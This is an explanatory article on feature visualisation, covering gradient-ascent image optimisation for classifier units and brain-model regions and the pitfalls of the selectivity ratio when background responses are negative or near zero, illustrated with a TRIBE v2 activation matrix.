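# Selectivity ratios for optimised visual stimuli

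## Feature visualisation and the question of specificity

Feature visualisation is a way to find out what one part of a neural network responds to. A program makes an image and adjusts it until that part responds strongly. Researchers use the method on image classifiers and, more recently, on models that predict activity in the human brain. The finished image may also excite many other parts. The selectivity ratio checks for this by dividing the response of the chosen part by the average response of the others.

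### Units, activations and gradient ascent

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights set during training, adds up the results and outputs a single number, its activation. In many networks, a unit outputs zero if the sum is negative. An image classifier takes pixels as input and has one output unit per category. CaffeNet, the classifier used in much of the early work on feature visualisation, has 1,000 output units, one for each category in the ImageNet photograph collection. A photograph of a bell pepper should activate the "bell pepper" unit more than any other output unit.

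Units in the middle layers have no such labels, and neuroscientists had faced the same problem with cells. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. Images that make a cell fire strongly are its preferred stimuli. One can look for a unit's preferred stimuli similarly, by running a large set of photographs through the network and keeping those that activate the unit most. But Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that photographs are ambiguous. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, it may be responding to the bird or to the branch. The collection may also lack the most informative images.

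The alternative is to build the image from scratch. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues set this out in 2009 as an optimisation problem:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, a_i(x)$$

Here *x* is an image, *a_i(x)* is the activation of unit *i* when the network receives that image, and *x\** is the image for which the activation is highest. Nobody can try every image, so in practice a program climbs towards a peak by gradient ascent. It starts from random noise and works out, for every pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The list of these rates of change is the gradient. The program shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

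$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon \, \frac{\partial a_i(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The step size *ε* is a small number that the researcher picks by trial. Feature visualisation involves much the same calculation as training a network, but it changes the image instead of the weights. The climb ends at a local peak, which may not be the highest.

Maximising *a_i(x)* alone usually produces an illegible image. The survey shows one that strongly activates CaffeNet's bell pepper unit, and that the network classifies as a bell pepper, but that looks to a person like coloured static. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty *R(x)* and maximise *a_i(x) − R(x)*. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, penalised the sum of the squared pixel values. Others have penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, jittered the image between steps, or confined the search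 to pictures that a second, image-generating network can produce. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, arrange these methods on a scale from weak to strong and note that the strong ones make it unclear which parts of a realistic picture come from the network under study and which from the method. All of these methods restrict the kind of image that can result, but none takes account of how other units respond, so a clean, recognisable picture is no evidence that the target alone responds to it.

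The core of the method has hardly changed. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the same objective and update rule. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies the technique to the features of a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The target can be anything with a computable gradient, such as a unit, a channel of units, or the mean of a group.

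### What the objective leaves out

The formula has a single activation in it. An image scores the same whether the rest of the layer stays quiet or responds just as strongly as the target, and the optimiser has no reason to prefer the first outcome. Other units also tend to get carried along. One small step up the gradient of unit *i* changes the activation of another unit *j* by approximately

$$\Delta a_j \approx \varepsilon \, \nabla a_i \cdot \nabla a_j$$

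which is the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. Take an image of only two pixels, and suppose the target's gradient is (3, 1) while a neighbouring unit's is (2, 1). A step of size 0.1 changes the pixels by 0.3 and 0.1. The target rises by 1.0 and the neighbour by 0.7, though the neighbour appears nowhere in the objective. A unit with gradient (−1, 3) would not move at all. Units in one layer all draw on the same earlier layers, so gradients that partly agree are what one should expect, above all between units for things that look alike.

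Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune note that an image optimised for CaffeNet's "hartebeest" unit is likely to excite the "impala" unit strongly as well, because the two African antelopes look alike. The image may even activate another unit more than the target. In that case, they write, it may not show what is unique about the target unit.

The observation goes back to *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016). They looked through the synthetic images for all of the classifier's output units and found many pairs that were hard or impossible to tell apart, including hartebeest and impala, and baboon and macaque. To check whether their method was at fault, they compared each synthetic image with the training photographs that most excited the same unit, and found that the photographs were just as alike. Differences visible in the photographs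 sometimes survived in the synthetic images, such as the impala's longer horns and yellower skin, while Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable in both. The overlap is therefore at least partly a property of the units. A hartebeest unit does respond to the general look of an antelope, so an image of that look accurately shows what excites the unit, but it is a poor guide to what excites that unit and not a neighbouring one. The comparisons were also made by eye, which is a poor way to judge how strongly an image drives a second unit.

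The 2019 survey gives two reasons for wanting selective stimuli, meaning images that excite the target and leave the rest of the layer alone. One is that they are easier to interpret, since they contain only visual features that belong to the target; neuroscientists prefer them on the same ground. The other comes from probability theory. Nguyen and colleagues treat feature visualisation as drawing samples from a distribution over images and categories, *p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)*. The first factor is how plausible *x* is as an image, and the second is the probability that it belongs to category *y*. Classifiers compute the second factor with the softmax function:

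$$p(y = i \mid x) = \frac{e^{a_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{a_j(x)}}$$

The denominator includes every unit's activation. Suppose an image activates the hartebeest and impala units at 10 each and all other units far less. The probability of "hartebeest" is then about one half. If another image raises both activations to 20, the score on the plain objective doubles, but the probability stays at about one half.

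Simonyan and colleagues chose the plain objective deliberately. They considered maximising the probability but decided against it, because an optimiser can raise one category's probability just by lowering the scores of the others. They maximised the raw score instead so that the search "concentrates only on the class in question", and reported that the probability version gave visually weaker results. Olah and colleagues also got weaker results with probabilities, although they suspect that the softmax may simply be harder to optimise through. Objectives that suppress other units exist, but for years the common practice was to maximise the target alone, so specificity has to be checked afterwards.

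### From units to brain regions

The same procedure works on models of the brain, provided they are differentiable from the predicted response back to the pixels. An encoding model predicts the brain's response to a stimulus. Researchers usually measure these responses with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that peak roughly five seconds after the stimulus. An encoding model typically passes the stimulus through a neural network already trained for another purpose. A second stage, fitted to responses recorded from people who saw or heard the same stimulus, then converts the network's activations into predicted brain responses.

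*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) presents a large example, Meta's TRIBE v2. Video, sound and text each pass through a separate pretrained network whose weights stay fixed. A further network is trained to combine these features over time and predict the fMRI signal at 20,484 vertices, or points on the cortical surface. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and recorded signals, over some 450 hours of recordings from 25 people. The trained model can predict the whole cortex's response to an image that nobody has been shown in a scanner.

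Single vertices are too small and noisy to be convenient targets, so studies average over a region of interest (ROI), a named patch of cortex. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimised images for seven visual regions. The table shows the preferences they list from earlier neuroscience and the number of vertices in each region.

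| Region | Full name | Known to respond to | Vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | primary visual cortex | small edges at particular orientations | 523 |
| V2 | secondary visual cortex | contours, textures and illusory edges, over larger areas of the image than V1 | 383 |
| V3 | third visual area | much the same as V2, over larger areas again | 242 |
| V4 | fourth visual area | curves, fragments of shapes, patches of colour | 180 |
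| MT | middle temporal area | the direction and speed of motion | 38 |
| FFA | fusiform face area | faces, more than other objects | 104 |
| PPA | parahippocampal place area | scenes, buildings, landscapes, spatial layout | 194 |

These are preferences, which are weaker than exclusive responses. In *Selective activations and functional connectivities to the sight of faces*, Rolls, Feng and Zhang (2024) analysed fMRI from 956 people who looked at still pictures of faces, scenes, body parts and tools, using the same atlas of 360 cortical regions as Bladon and Bent. For each region, they subtracted the mean response to all four kinds of picture from the response to one kind. In the left hemisphere, faces gave the highest value in the region that Bladon and Bent use as FFA, and scenes gave raised values in the three regions that make up their PPA. But both areas also responded well to the four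 kinds of picture taken together, and faces selectively raised activity in parietal, language-related and even somatosensory cortex. Since real faces activate much more than FFA, an image that activated FFA alone would be more selective than anything people see in daily life.

TRIBE v2 reproduces some of these preferences. When d'Ascoli and colleagues gave it the test pictures from a standard brain-mapping experiment, faces picked out FFA and places picked out PPA. Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, compared moving with static dots and found that 22% of the most motion-selective vertices (the top 1%) lay in the motion area MT+, which covers 0.42% of the cortex. But the audit found no map of the left, right, upper and lower parts of the visual field in V1 to V3, where the human brain has a very orderly one. This is probably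 because TRIBE v2 averages its video features over the whole frame before making predictions. An image optimised for the modelled V1 may therefore give some evidence of which patterns suit the region, but hardly any of where in the visual field they should be.

Lack of specificity is at least as serious a problem here as in classifiers. Bladon and Bent report that maximising the target region alone tends to produce images that drive many regions at once, because the predictions for nearby regions are correlated and the optimiser uses what they share.

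### Why a predicted response can be negative

Many units in a classifier cannot go below zero. Predicted fMRI responses can, and often do, because of how researchers scale the recordings. The raw signal comes in arbitrary units that differ between vertices and between scanning sessions. To put everything on one footing, d'Ascoli and colleagues converted each vertex's signal to z-scores within each session:

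$$z = \frac{y - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *y* is the reading, *μ* is the vertex's average over the session and *σ* is its standard deviation. If a vertex averages 500 with a standard deviation of 5, a reading of 498 becomes −0.4. They then removed slow drifts and trained the model on the result, so its predictions come out on roughly the same scale. A prediction of −0.4 means that the vertex is less active than it usually was during the films and stories of the training sessions. Zero is an average level of activity, not silence. A blank screen need not produce it, and neither need random noise: Bladon and Bent's noise images gave a predicted response of −0.21 in MT.

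Negative numbers in brain imaging can also come from subtracting one condition from another. In *A common neural substrate for processing scenes and egomotion-compatible visual motion*, the response of MT+ to scenes minus its response to faces was negative. This means that faces excited the area more than scenes did, not necessarily that scenes pushed it below its resting level.

An image optimised for FFA might show two eyes and the ridge of a nose, and have a high predicted response in FFA. V4, MT and much of the remaining cortex might respond to it nearly as strongly, but this can't be inferred from the image or its predicted FFA response. The selectivity ratio takes those other responses into account to assess whether the image shows what is particular to the target or what excites many units.

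## The selectivity ratio and a study that uses it

### Definition

Suppose a program has optimised an image *x* for unit *i* in a group of *n* units. The target activation *t* is that unit's response to the image. The background *m* is the mean response of the other *n* − 1 units to the same image. The selectivity ratio divides one by the other:

$$R = \frac{t}{m}, \qquad t = a_i(x), \qquad m = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} a_j(x)$$

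If the target responds at 6 and three other units respond at 1, 2 and 3, the background is 2 and the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means the target responds as much as the others do on average. Multiplying all of a network's activations by the same factor doesn't change the ratio. The average excludes the target. If it included the target and no response was negative, the ratio could never exceed *n*, so a study of seven brain regions could not report a ratio above 7.

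A ratio well above 1 does not guarantee that the target is the most active unit. If the target responds at 6 and the three other units respond at 8, 1 and 0, the background is 3 and the ratio is 2, but the unit at 8 responds more strongly than the target. Nguyen and colleagues set a stricter standard for selective stimuli, under which the target should have the highest activation in its layer.

Neuroscientists often prefer a normalised index, which divides the difference between two responses by their sum. For positive responses, dividing the top and bottom of this index by *m* turns it into a function of the ratio alone:

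$$\frac{t-m}{t+m} = \frac{t/m - 1}{t/m + 1} = \frac{R-1}{R+1}$$

The slope of this function is 2/(*R* + 1)², which is always positive, so a higher ratio always means a higher index. The two measures therefore rank any set of images in the same order. They differ in how they space them out:

| Ratio | 1 | 2 | 3.59 | 13.33 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised index | 0 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

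The spacing matters when averaging over several images. Suppose one method produces two images with ratios of 2 and 20, and another produces two images, each with a ratio of 8. The first method has the higher mean ratio (11 against 8) but the lower mean index (0.62 against 0.78). A paper that reports only an average should therefore make clear whether it averaged the ratios or the indices.

### How Bladon and Bent made their images

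Bladon and Bent wanted to know whether TRIBE v2 has learned what each visual region responds to. Accurate predictions don't show this on their own, because two models can fit the same recordings equally well but differ in which images they predict will excite a region most.

Their set-up chains two networks, both with fixed weights. V-JEPA 2, a 40-layer video network, takes 64 frames of 256 × 256 pixels. TRIBE v2 takes features from two of V-JEPA 2's layers and predicts the response at each point on the cortex. The program repeats one image 64 times to make a motionless video. V-JEPA 2 processes frames in pairs, and since the pairs are identical, the program has to compute only one, which cuts the work by a factor of 32.

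TRIBE v2 also expects sound and text, and Bladon and Bent filled those inputs with zeros. Training partly prepared the model for this, because d'Ascoli and colleagues randomly blanked each type of input with a probability of 0.3, always leaving at least one. The treatment of missing sound can still change the results. When Strawa removed the silent soundtrack from his videos of moving and static dots, the share of the most motion-selective vertices that lay in MT+ fell from 22% to 11%. The area still stood out clearly, but predictions for MT are evidently sensitive to details unrelated to the picture.

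The program adjusts the image's Fourier spectrum instead of adjusting its pixels directly. The spectrum is a list of the waves that add up to the image, from broad gradations of light to fine texture. In the main runs, it covers a 64 × 64 grid, which the program pads with zeros to 256 × 256 and then converts to greyscale pixels. Because of the padding, the finished image is full size but has no very fine detail.

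Bladon and Bent ran five restarts for each of the seven regions, each from a different random starting point and lasting 3,000 steps, which produced 35 images. They used the same settings throughout, so any differences between the images come from the choice of region or from chance. They ran everything on a single consumer graphics card, which is why they stopped at five restarts and did no significance tests. For comparison, they also ran five random-noise images through the model for each region.

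### The objective

The program minimises a loss with three terms. Writing *T* for the vertices in the target region, *T̄* for all other vertices on the cortex, *ŷ_v* for the predicted response at vertex *v* and *S* for the spectrum, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{v \in T}\hat{y}_v \;+\; \beta\,\frac{1}{|\bar{T}|}\sum_{v \in \bar{T}}\hat{y}_v \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert S\rVert^2$$

The first term is the target activation, with a minus sign because the program minimises the loss. Minimising this term alone would be plain activation maximisation.

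The second term penalises the mean response of the rest of the cortex. Bladon and Bent set *β* to 1, so a mean rise of 0.1 there cancels a rise of 0.1 in the target. The response outside the target can still rise, because a change that raises the target by 0.3 and everything else by 0.2 lowers the loss, and the program will accept it.

The third term penalises the total energy of the spectrum to discourage the fine, high-contrast texture that gradient ascent tends to produce. Bladon and Bent chose *λ* = 0.001 because it was the smallest value that visibly suppressed this texture without changing the broad structure.

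They call this objective "global lift". Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, had already used its first two terms on image classifiers, maximising a target unit's activation minus the mean activation of all other units in the layer. They then counted how many units in the layer responded more strongly to the finished image than the target did. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, the count was only slightly lower than when they maximised the target's activation alone. Subtracting the mean therefore doesn't guarantee a selective image, so researchers still have to measure the result.

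This objective optimises the difference between target and background activation, which can rank images differently from the selectivity ratio. An image with a target activation of 0.5 and a background activation of 0.25 scores higher on the difference than one with 0.3 and 0.1 (0.25 against 0.20), but lower on the ratio (2 against 3).

The two backgrounds also cover different parts of the brain. Bladon and Bent's ratio uses the other regions in the study, whereas the loss uses the whole cortex outside the target. For FFA, that is 20,380 vertices, of which 1,560 (about 8%) belong to the six other regions. MT has 38 of these. Lowering MT's response by 0.1 would improve the loss by less than 0.0002, so the loss barely penalises a high response in MT.

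### The activation matrix

For each region, Bladon and Bent kept the restart with the highest final target activation and recorded the predicted response of all seven regions to its image. Each row below is one image and each column is one region, with the target in bold. The last column, lift over noise, is the target activation minus the target region's mean response to the noise images.

| Image optimised for | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | MT | FFA | PPA | Lift over noise |
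|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | **0.155** | 0.123 | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.448 | −0.102 | 0.022 | +0.179 |
| V2 | 0.158 | **0.138** | 0.119 | 0.126 | −0.320 | −0.029 | 0.023 | +0.143 |
| V3 | 0.123 | 0.127 | **0.179** | 0.251 | 0.000 | 0.123 | 0.032 | +0.183 |
| V4 | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.128 | **0.292** | −0.015 | 0.144 | 0.073 | +0.248 |
| MT | −0.076 | −0.045 | 0.040 | 0.144 | **0.490** | 0.152 | 0.068 | +0.700 |
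| FFA | −0.084 | −0.047 | 0.006 | 0.120 | 0.189 | **0.339** | −0.147 | +0.359 |
| PPA | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.132 | −0.299 | −0.125 | **0.266** | +0.237 |

In the caption, Bladon and Bent write that the target is the most active region in every row except V3, whose image excites V4 more (0.251 against 0.179). V2 is a second exception, because its image excites V1 (0.158) more than V2 (0.138). Their discussion compares the 0.158 with V1's response to its own image (0.155), which is a comparison down the column, not along the row. The target is the most active region in five of the seven rows. The V3 image has a ratio of about 1.6, so it would pass a test based on the ratio alone even though it excites V4 more than V3.

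Both failures are among the early visual areas, where overlap is expected. Bladon and Bent point out that V2 and V3 build on features from V1, and that images for V1 and V2 are sometimes hard to tell apart by eye. TRIBE v2 averages video features over the frame, which may make these areas harder to separate, and d'Ascoli and colleagues expected the averaging to hurt predictions in low-level visual areas. If position helps distinguish V1 from V3, the averaging leaves the model little information to separate them.

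Selectivity is better in the higher regions, where FFA and PPA each have a negative response to the other's image. The FFA images contain eyes, noses and jaws, while the PPA images are fields of parallel lines that don't obviously depict a place. The FFA image also excites MT (0.189) and V4 (0.120), so it is far from exclusive to FFA.

MT has the highest target activation in the matrix, even though it is a motion area and the images are still. All five of its images show radial or diagonal streaks, like those in a long-exposure photograph. Bladon and Bent give two reasons for the high activation besides the fit between image and region. Noise drives MT's activation well below zero, which leaves more room for it to rise, and an average over 38 vertices is easier to raise than an average over several hundred.

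The matrix has one image per region, which Bladon and Bent chose for its target activation, not its selectivity. Another restart might have produced an image with slightly lower target activation but much lower background activation. The matrix also has many negative entries, which can make ratios computed from it hard to interpret.

### A ratio of 3.59 and a ratio of 13.33

Bladon and Bent report the ratio itself for only one region, FFA, in a comparison of two ways to run the optimisation. The ratio was 3.59 when the program worked at full resolution from the start, and 13.33 when it began at 64 × 64, moved to 128 × 128 and finished at 256 × 256.

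Their explanation is that starting small makes the program settle the overall layout of the image before the fine waves that carry detail become available. With full resolution from the beginning, the program can instead build up texture that excites the region without resembling anything. It has far more freedom at full resolution, since a colour spectrum has about 198,000 adjustable numbers for a 256 × 256 image, compared with about 12,700 for a 64 × 64 image.

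This account is plausible, and another of their comparisons supports it. An FFA image made in colour at 64 × 64 reached almost the same activation as the greyscale one (0.343 against 0.339), but it had a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture over the face. Colour triples the number of adjustable values, and the program seems to have used the extra ones to add texture.

In greyscale, however, Bladon and Bent found the three-stage schedule "not obviously better" on overall selectivity than staying at 64 × 64 throughout, so they used the simpler version for the main results. This doesn't contradict their explanation, because both greyscale versions started small, with no run that started at full resolution for comparison. The result suggests that the benefit comes from keeping fine detail out early on, and that adding it later contributes little.

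It is harder to tell how much the image improved, because Bladon and Bent do not report the activations behind the two ratios or the spread across restarts. If the target activation was 0.339 both times, as in the main run, the mean response of the other regions would have been 0.339 / 3.59 = 0.094 in one case and 0.339 / 13.33 = 0.025 in the other. The ratio nearly quadrupled, but the mean response of the other regions would have fallen by only 0.069, about a fifth of the target activation.

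A stronger response in FFA could hardly explain the rise in the ratio from 3.59 to 13.33 by itself. With the background fixed at 0.094, the target activation would have had to reach 1.26, and the highest value in the matrix is 0.490. Most of the change must have come from a lower background, though not necessarily from all six regions. A fall of 0.069 in their mean is a total of 0.41, and MT alone could account for that, since its responses in the matrix range from −0.448 to 0.490. The image could therefore activate the non-target regions less in general, or it could activate V4 as much as before and MT less.

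### Selective images and selective units

Much of the literature on "selectivity" in neural networks is about something else. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how far a unit prefers one class of images to the rest:

$$\text{class selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here *μ*_max is the unit's mean response to the class that excites it most, and *μ*_−max is its mean response to all other classes. In networks whose units cannot have negative responses, the result lies between 0 (the same mean response to every class) and 1 (no response to any class but one). The formula has the same form as the normalised index, but class selectivity compares one unit's responses to different images (a column of the response matrix), while the selectivity ratio compares different units' responses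 to one image (a row).

A unit can have high class selectivity and a low selectivity ratio, or the reverse. If a unit responds at 10 to faces and at 1 to everything else, while all the other units in its layer respond at 10 to every image, its class selectivity is 0.82 but its selectivity ratio for a face is 1. If a unit responds at 10 to every image while all the others in its layer respond at 1, its class selectivity is 0 but its selectivity ratio for any image is 10.

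Chen and colleagues found something like the first case in practice. In the early layers of their small network, images optimised for highly class-selective units tended to excite many other units more than the target. Images for less selective units did so less. This pattern weakened in deeper layers and disappeared in the last layer before the output, where units were highly class-selective but hardly any other unit responded more strongly than the target to its optimised image. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, they saw no clear relationship. Their count compares raw activations, so a unit that always responds weakly may rank below others even on its ideal image, which could explain part of the effect. Either way, one can infer little from a unit's class selectivity about whether an image optimised for it will be specific.

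Morcos and colleagues devised their index to find out whether selective units matter to a network. They silenced units one at a time by fixing their output at zero and measured how much the network's performance fell. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the drop in performance from silencing it was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units were, if anything, less important. They acknowledged that the index is an imperfect measure of information, since a unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low score. They repeated their analyses with mutual information, which does capture information spread across classes, and got similar results.

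### Why the measures disagreed in AlexNet

By 2020 researchers were using several measures of unit selectivity and had drawn opposite conclusions from them. Some described units in the middle layers of image classifiers as object detectors, and others doubted that such units mattered. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied the competing measures to the same units. They recorded how about 5,200 units in the last three hidden layers (conv5, fc6 and fc7) of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, responded to the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly.

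Class selectivity made the network look highly specialised, with 1,487 of the 2,239 fc7 units examined scoring above 0.9. Only 14 units scored above 0.9 on precision, which is the share of a unit's most exciting photographs that belong to a single class. Some units, such as the first two in the table below, scored near the top on one measure and near the bottom on the other. The last two scored highly on both. Precision in the table is based on the top 100 photographs.

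| Unit | Class selectivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| fc7, unit 31 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| fc6, unit 582 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| fc6, unit 1199 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| fc7, unit 255 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Gale and colleagues' third measure, stricter than the other two, was the percentage of photographs of a unit's preferred class that activated the unit more than every photograph of any other class. A perfect detector would score 100%. The best unit in the sample, unit 255 in fc7, scored 8%.

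Unit 1199 of fc6 illustrates the problem. It is a poor detector of Monarch butterflies, even though they account for 59 of the 60 photographs that excite it most. Those 59 are about 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the collection, and another 72 do not excite the unit at all. Lowering the threshold to catch more Monarchs also admits photographs of other things. At the threshold that best balanced missed Monarchs against false alarms, over 99% of the photographs that passed were not Monarchs.

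That last figure is less bad than it sounds, because only about one photograph in 580 shows a Monarch. Even a unit that wrongly accepted just 1% of the other photographs would accept some 7,200 of them, against at most 1,241 photographs of Monarchs. Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers, but they accept that this depends partly on how strictly a detector is defined. Their finding that the measures disagree doesn't depend on that definition.

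The two measures disagree because class selectivity depends on averages over all photographs, while precision depends only on the few that produce the strongest responses. Most units in these layers don't respond to most photographs. For example, about 597,000 of the responses recorded from the butterfly unit were exactly zero. With so many zeros, the average for the other classes is tiny, so almost any response to the preferred class gives a high class selectivity score. Gale and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which a unit responds to only one photograph. Its class selectivity is 1, the maximum, even though it doesn't respond to any other photograph in the class.

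The measure can also fail in the other direction. If a unit responds at about 0.9 to one class and 0.8 to all the others, its class selectivity is only 0.06, even though the photographs that excite it most may all come from that class.

A unit can have a high score for more than one class. Gale and colleagues recomputed the index for each unit's second-favourite class and got nearly the same values, with a mean of 0.831 in fc7 compared with 0.848 for the favourite. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but its highest precision for any class was 0.14, for orangutans.

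They also compared the measures with feature visualisation by showing volunteers panels of images optimised for a unit and asking whether they could see a common object. In fc6, only 3% of units had images in which at least 80% of viewers saw one. The object matched the class with the highest class selectivity for about 19% of those units. For output units, which have a class by design, the match rate was 95%. A recognisable image is therefore weak evidence about which class a hidden unit prefers on average.

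### Later versions and tests

Researchers kept using the class selectivity index after 2020, sometimes in altered form. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) kept the formula unchanged, partly because it is differentiable, which lets researchers train a network to be more or less selective and see how its accuracy changes. *Feature contamination* (2024) adapted the formula to networks with negative activations by taking absolute values in the denominator and adding a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. This keeps the score within bounds, but whenever the highest class mean is positive and the overall mean is negative, the numerator and denominator are practically equal, so the unit scores 1 no matter how large the gap between the means is.

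Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures of how well a concept describes a unit. They took a concept that fits the unit, removed half of its labels at random or added wrong ones, and checked whether the score fell. Only five measures, including ordinary correlation, passed both tests. One of the measures that failed was the numerator of class selectivity, which is the difference between a unit's mean response with and without the concept.

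A difference of means can miss deleted labels. Suppose a class makes up one image in a thousand and excites a unit at 10, while everything else excites it at 1. If half of the labels are deleted, the images that keep theirs still average 10. The images that lose their labels join a group so large that its average rises only from 1 to about 1.005. Class selectivity stays at 0.82, although the concept now covers only half of the images that strongly excite the unit.

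*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) defines selectivity differently, using information theory. For each concept, it measures how unusual a neuron's mutual information with that concept is among all neurons and expresses this as a surprisal, which is higher for rarer results. A neuron's selectivity for a concept is its surprisal for that concept divided by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts. According to the paper, smaller sets of concepts tend to give higher values. For example, a neuron with a surprisal of 3 for one concept and 1 for each of three others has a selectivity of 0.5 for the first concept, but this rises to 0.75 if two of the others are left out.

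## Negative and near-zero background activation

The selectivity ratio divides one response by another, which only makes sense if zero means no response. For example, 20 °C looks like twice 10 °C, but on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the same temperatures are 293 and 283, a ratio of 1.04. The background response must also be above zero, because with a negative denominator the ratio no longer measures how many times more strongly the target responds.

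In TRIBE v2's predictions, zero is roughly each vertex's average level during a training session, and below-average responses are as ordinary as above-average ones. The mean of six regions can therefore be positive, negative or very close to zero.

### Ratios for the seven images

Bladon and Bent give a selectivity ratio only for FFA, in their comparison of optimisation schedules, but the ratio can be calculated for every image from their activation matrix. The ratios below, which do not appear in their paper, are each target activation divided by the mean of the other six responses in the same row.

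| Image optimised for | Target activation | Background | Ratio | Most active region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.155 | −0.039 | −4.0 | V1 |
| V2 | 0.138 | 0.013 | 10.8 | V1 |
| V3 | 0.179 | 0.109 | 1.6 | V4 |
| V4 | 0.292 | 0.074 | 4.0 | V4 |
| MT | 0.490 | 0.047 | 10.4 | MT |
| FFA | 0.339 | 0.006 | 55.0 | FFA |
| PPA | 0.266 | −0.034 | −7.7 | PPA |

V2 and MT have nearly the same ratio, but their images differ greatly in how selectively they excite the target region. The MT image excites MT more than three times as strongly as any other region. The V2 image excites another region more strongly than V2, and V4 almost as strongly as V2. Its ratio is high because MT's response of −0.320 cancels most of the combined response of V1, V3 and V4 (0.403). If MT had responded at zero, the ratio would have been 2.1.

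PPA has the lowest selectivity ratio of the seven regions, although its image excites PPA twice as strongly as it excites V4, the runner-up. The ratio is low because the image pushes activation in MT and FFA well below average, which a selective image should do.

FFA's ratio of 55 is four times the best figure that Bladon and Bent report for the region (13.33), but if the target activation was about the same in both runs, the backgrounds differed by only 0.02. The matrix gives three decimal places, so rounding alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from 51 to 60.

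Better suppression can turn a high ratio negative. In an earlier run for FFA, Bladon and Bent penalised only V4 and MT, the two regions that tended to respond along with it. MT's response was 0.05, compared with 0.19 in the main run, and V4's was 0.11, compared with 0.12. FFA's own activation was somewhat lower, at 0.289. If the other four regions responded as they did in the main run, the background was about −0.019 and the ratio was about −15, down from 55 in the main run, mainly because MT responded less.

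### What happens as the background crosses zero

If the target activation stays at 0.339 while the background falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, the ratio rises from 3.39 to 33.9 to 339. The ratio is undefined at a background of zero and is −339 at −0.001. As the background becomes more negative, the ratio moves back towards zero, reaching −3.39 at −0.1. Among images with the same target activation and a negative background, those that suppress the other regions most therefore have the ratios closest to zero, and a reader who ignored the minus sign would take them for the least selective.

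If the target and background activations are both negative, the ratio is positive, but a ratio above 1 means the image suppresses the target more than the background. For example, a target activation of −0.5 and a background activation of −0.1 give a ratio of 5.

The normalised index, (*t* − *m*)/(*t* + *m*), is more stable than the ratio when the background is near zero. Its denominator reaches zero only when *m* = −*t*, so the index changes smoothly as *m* passes through zero. But when *m* is negative, the index exceeds 1, its supposed maximum. Among the seven images, the V1 image has the highest index, 1.67, and the PPA image the second highest, 1.30. V1's top rank is odd, because its image excites V2 about four-fifths as strongly as it excites V1. The index and the ratio rank images in the same order only while the background is positive, and V1 and PPA come last on the ratio.

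### Moving the zero point

Suppose someone redefines zero so that every response goes up by the same amount *c*. The ratio becomes

$$R(c) = \frac{t+c}{m+c} = 1 + \frac{t-m}{m+c}$$

Adding a constant *c* to every response leaves the difference *t* − *m* unchanged, but if that difference isn't zero, some choice of *c* can give the ratio any value except 1. For the FFA image, raising all responses by 0.02 reduces the ratio from 55 to 14, and raising them by 0.1 reduces it to 4.1. Lowering them by 0.01 changes it to −86.

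TRIBE v2 does not specify which zero is right. The z-score's zero is the session average, which depends partly on what was on the screen. For example, if an FFA vertex averages 500 over a session with a standard deviation of 5, a raw reading of 505 for a face has a z-score of 1. If the film had contained more close-ups, the average might have been 502, and with the same standard deviation the same reading would have had a z-score of 0.6.

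The output units of an image classifier have a similar problem. Adding the same constant *c* to all of their activations leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because a factor of *e^c* cancels from the numerator and denominator. If the "hartebeest" unit has an activation of 10 and the other units average 2, the ratio is 5. Adding 10 to every activation lowers the ratio to 1.7 without changing the network's predictions.

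For a brain model, the response to random noise is a natural alternative zero point. Bladon and Bent report each target's lift over noise, so subtracting the lift from the target activation gives that region's mean response to noise. The table shows this calculation for the FFA image.

| Region | Response to the FFA image | Response to noise | Lift over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFA | 0.339 | −0.020 | 0.359 |
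| MT | 0.189 | −0.210 | 0.399 |
| V4 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.076 |
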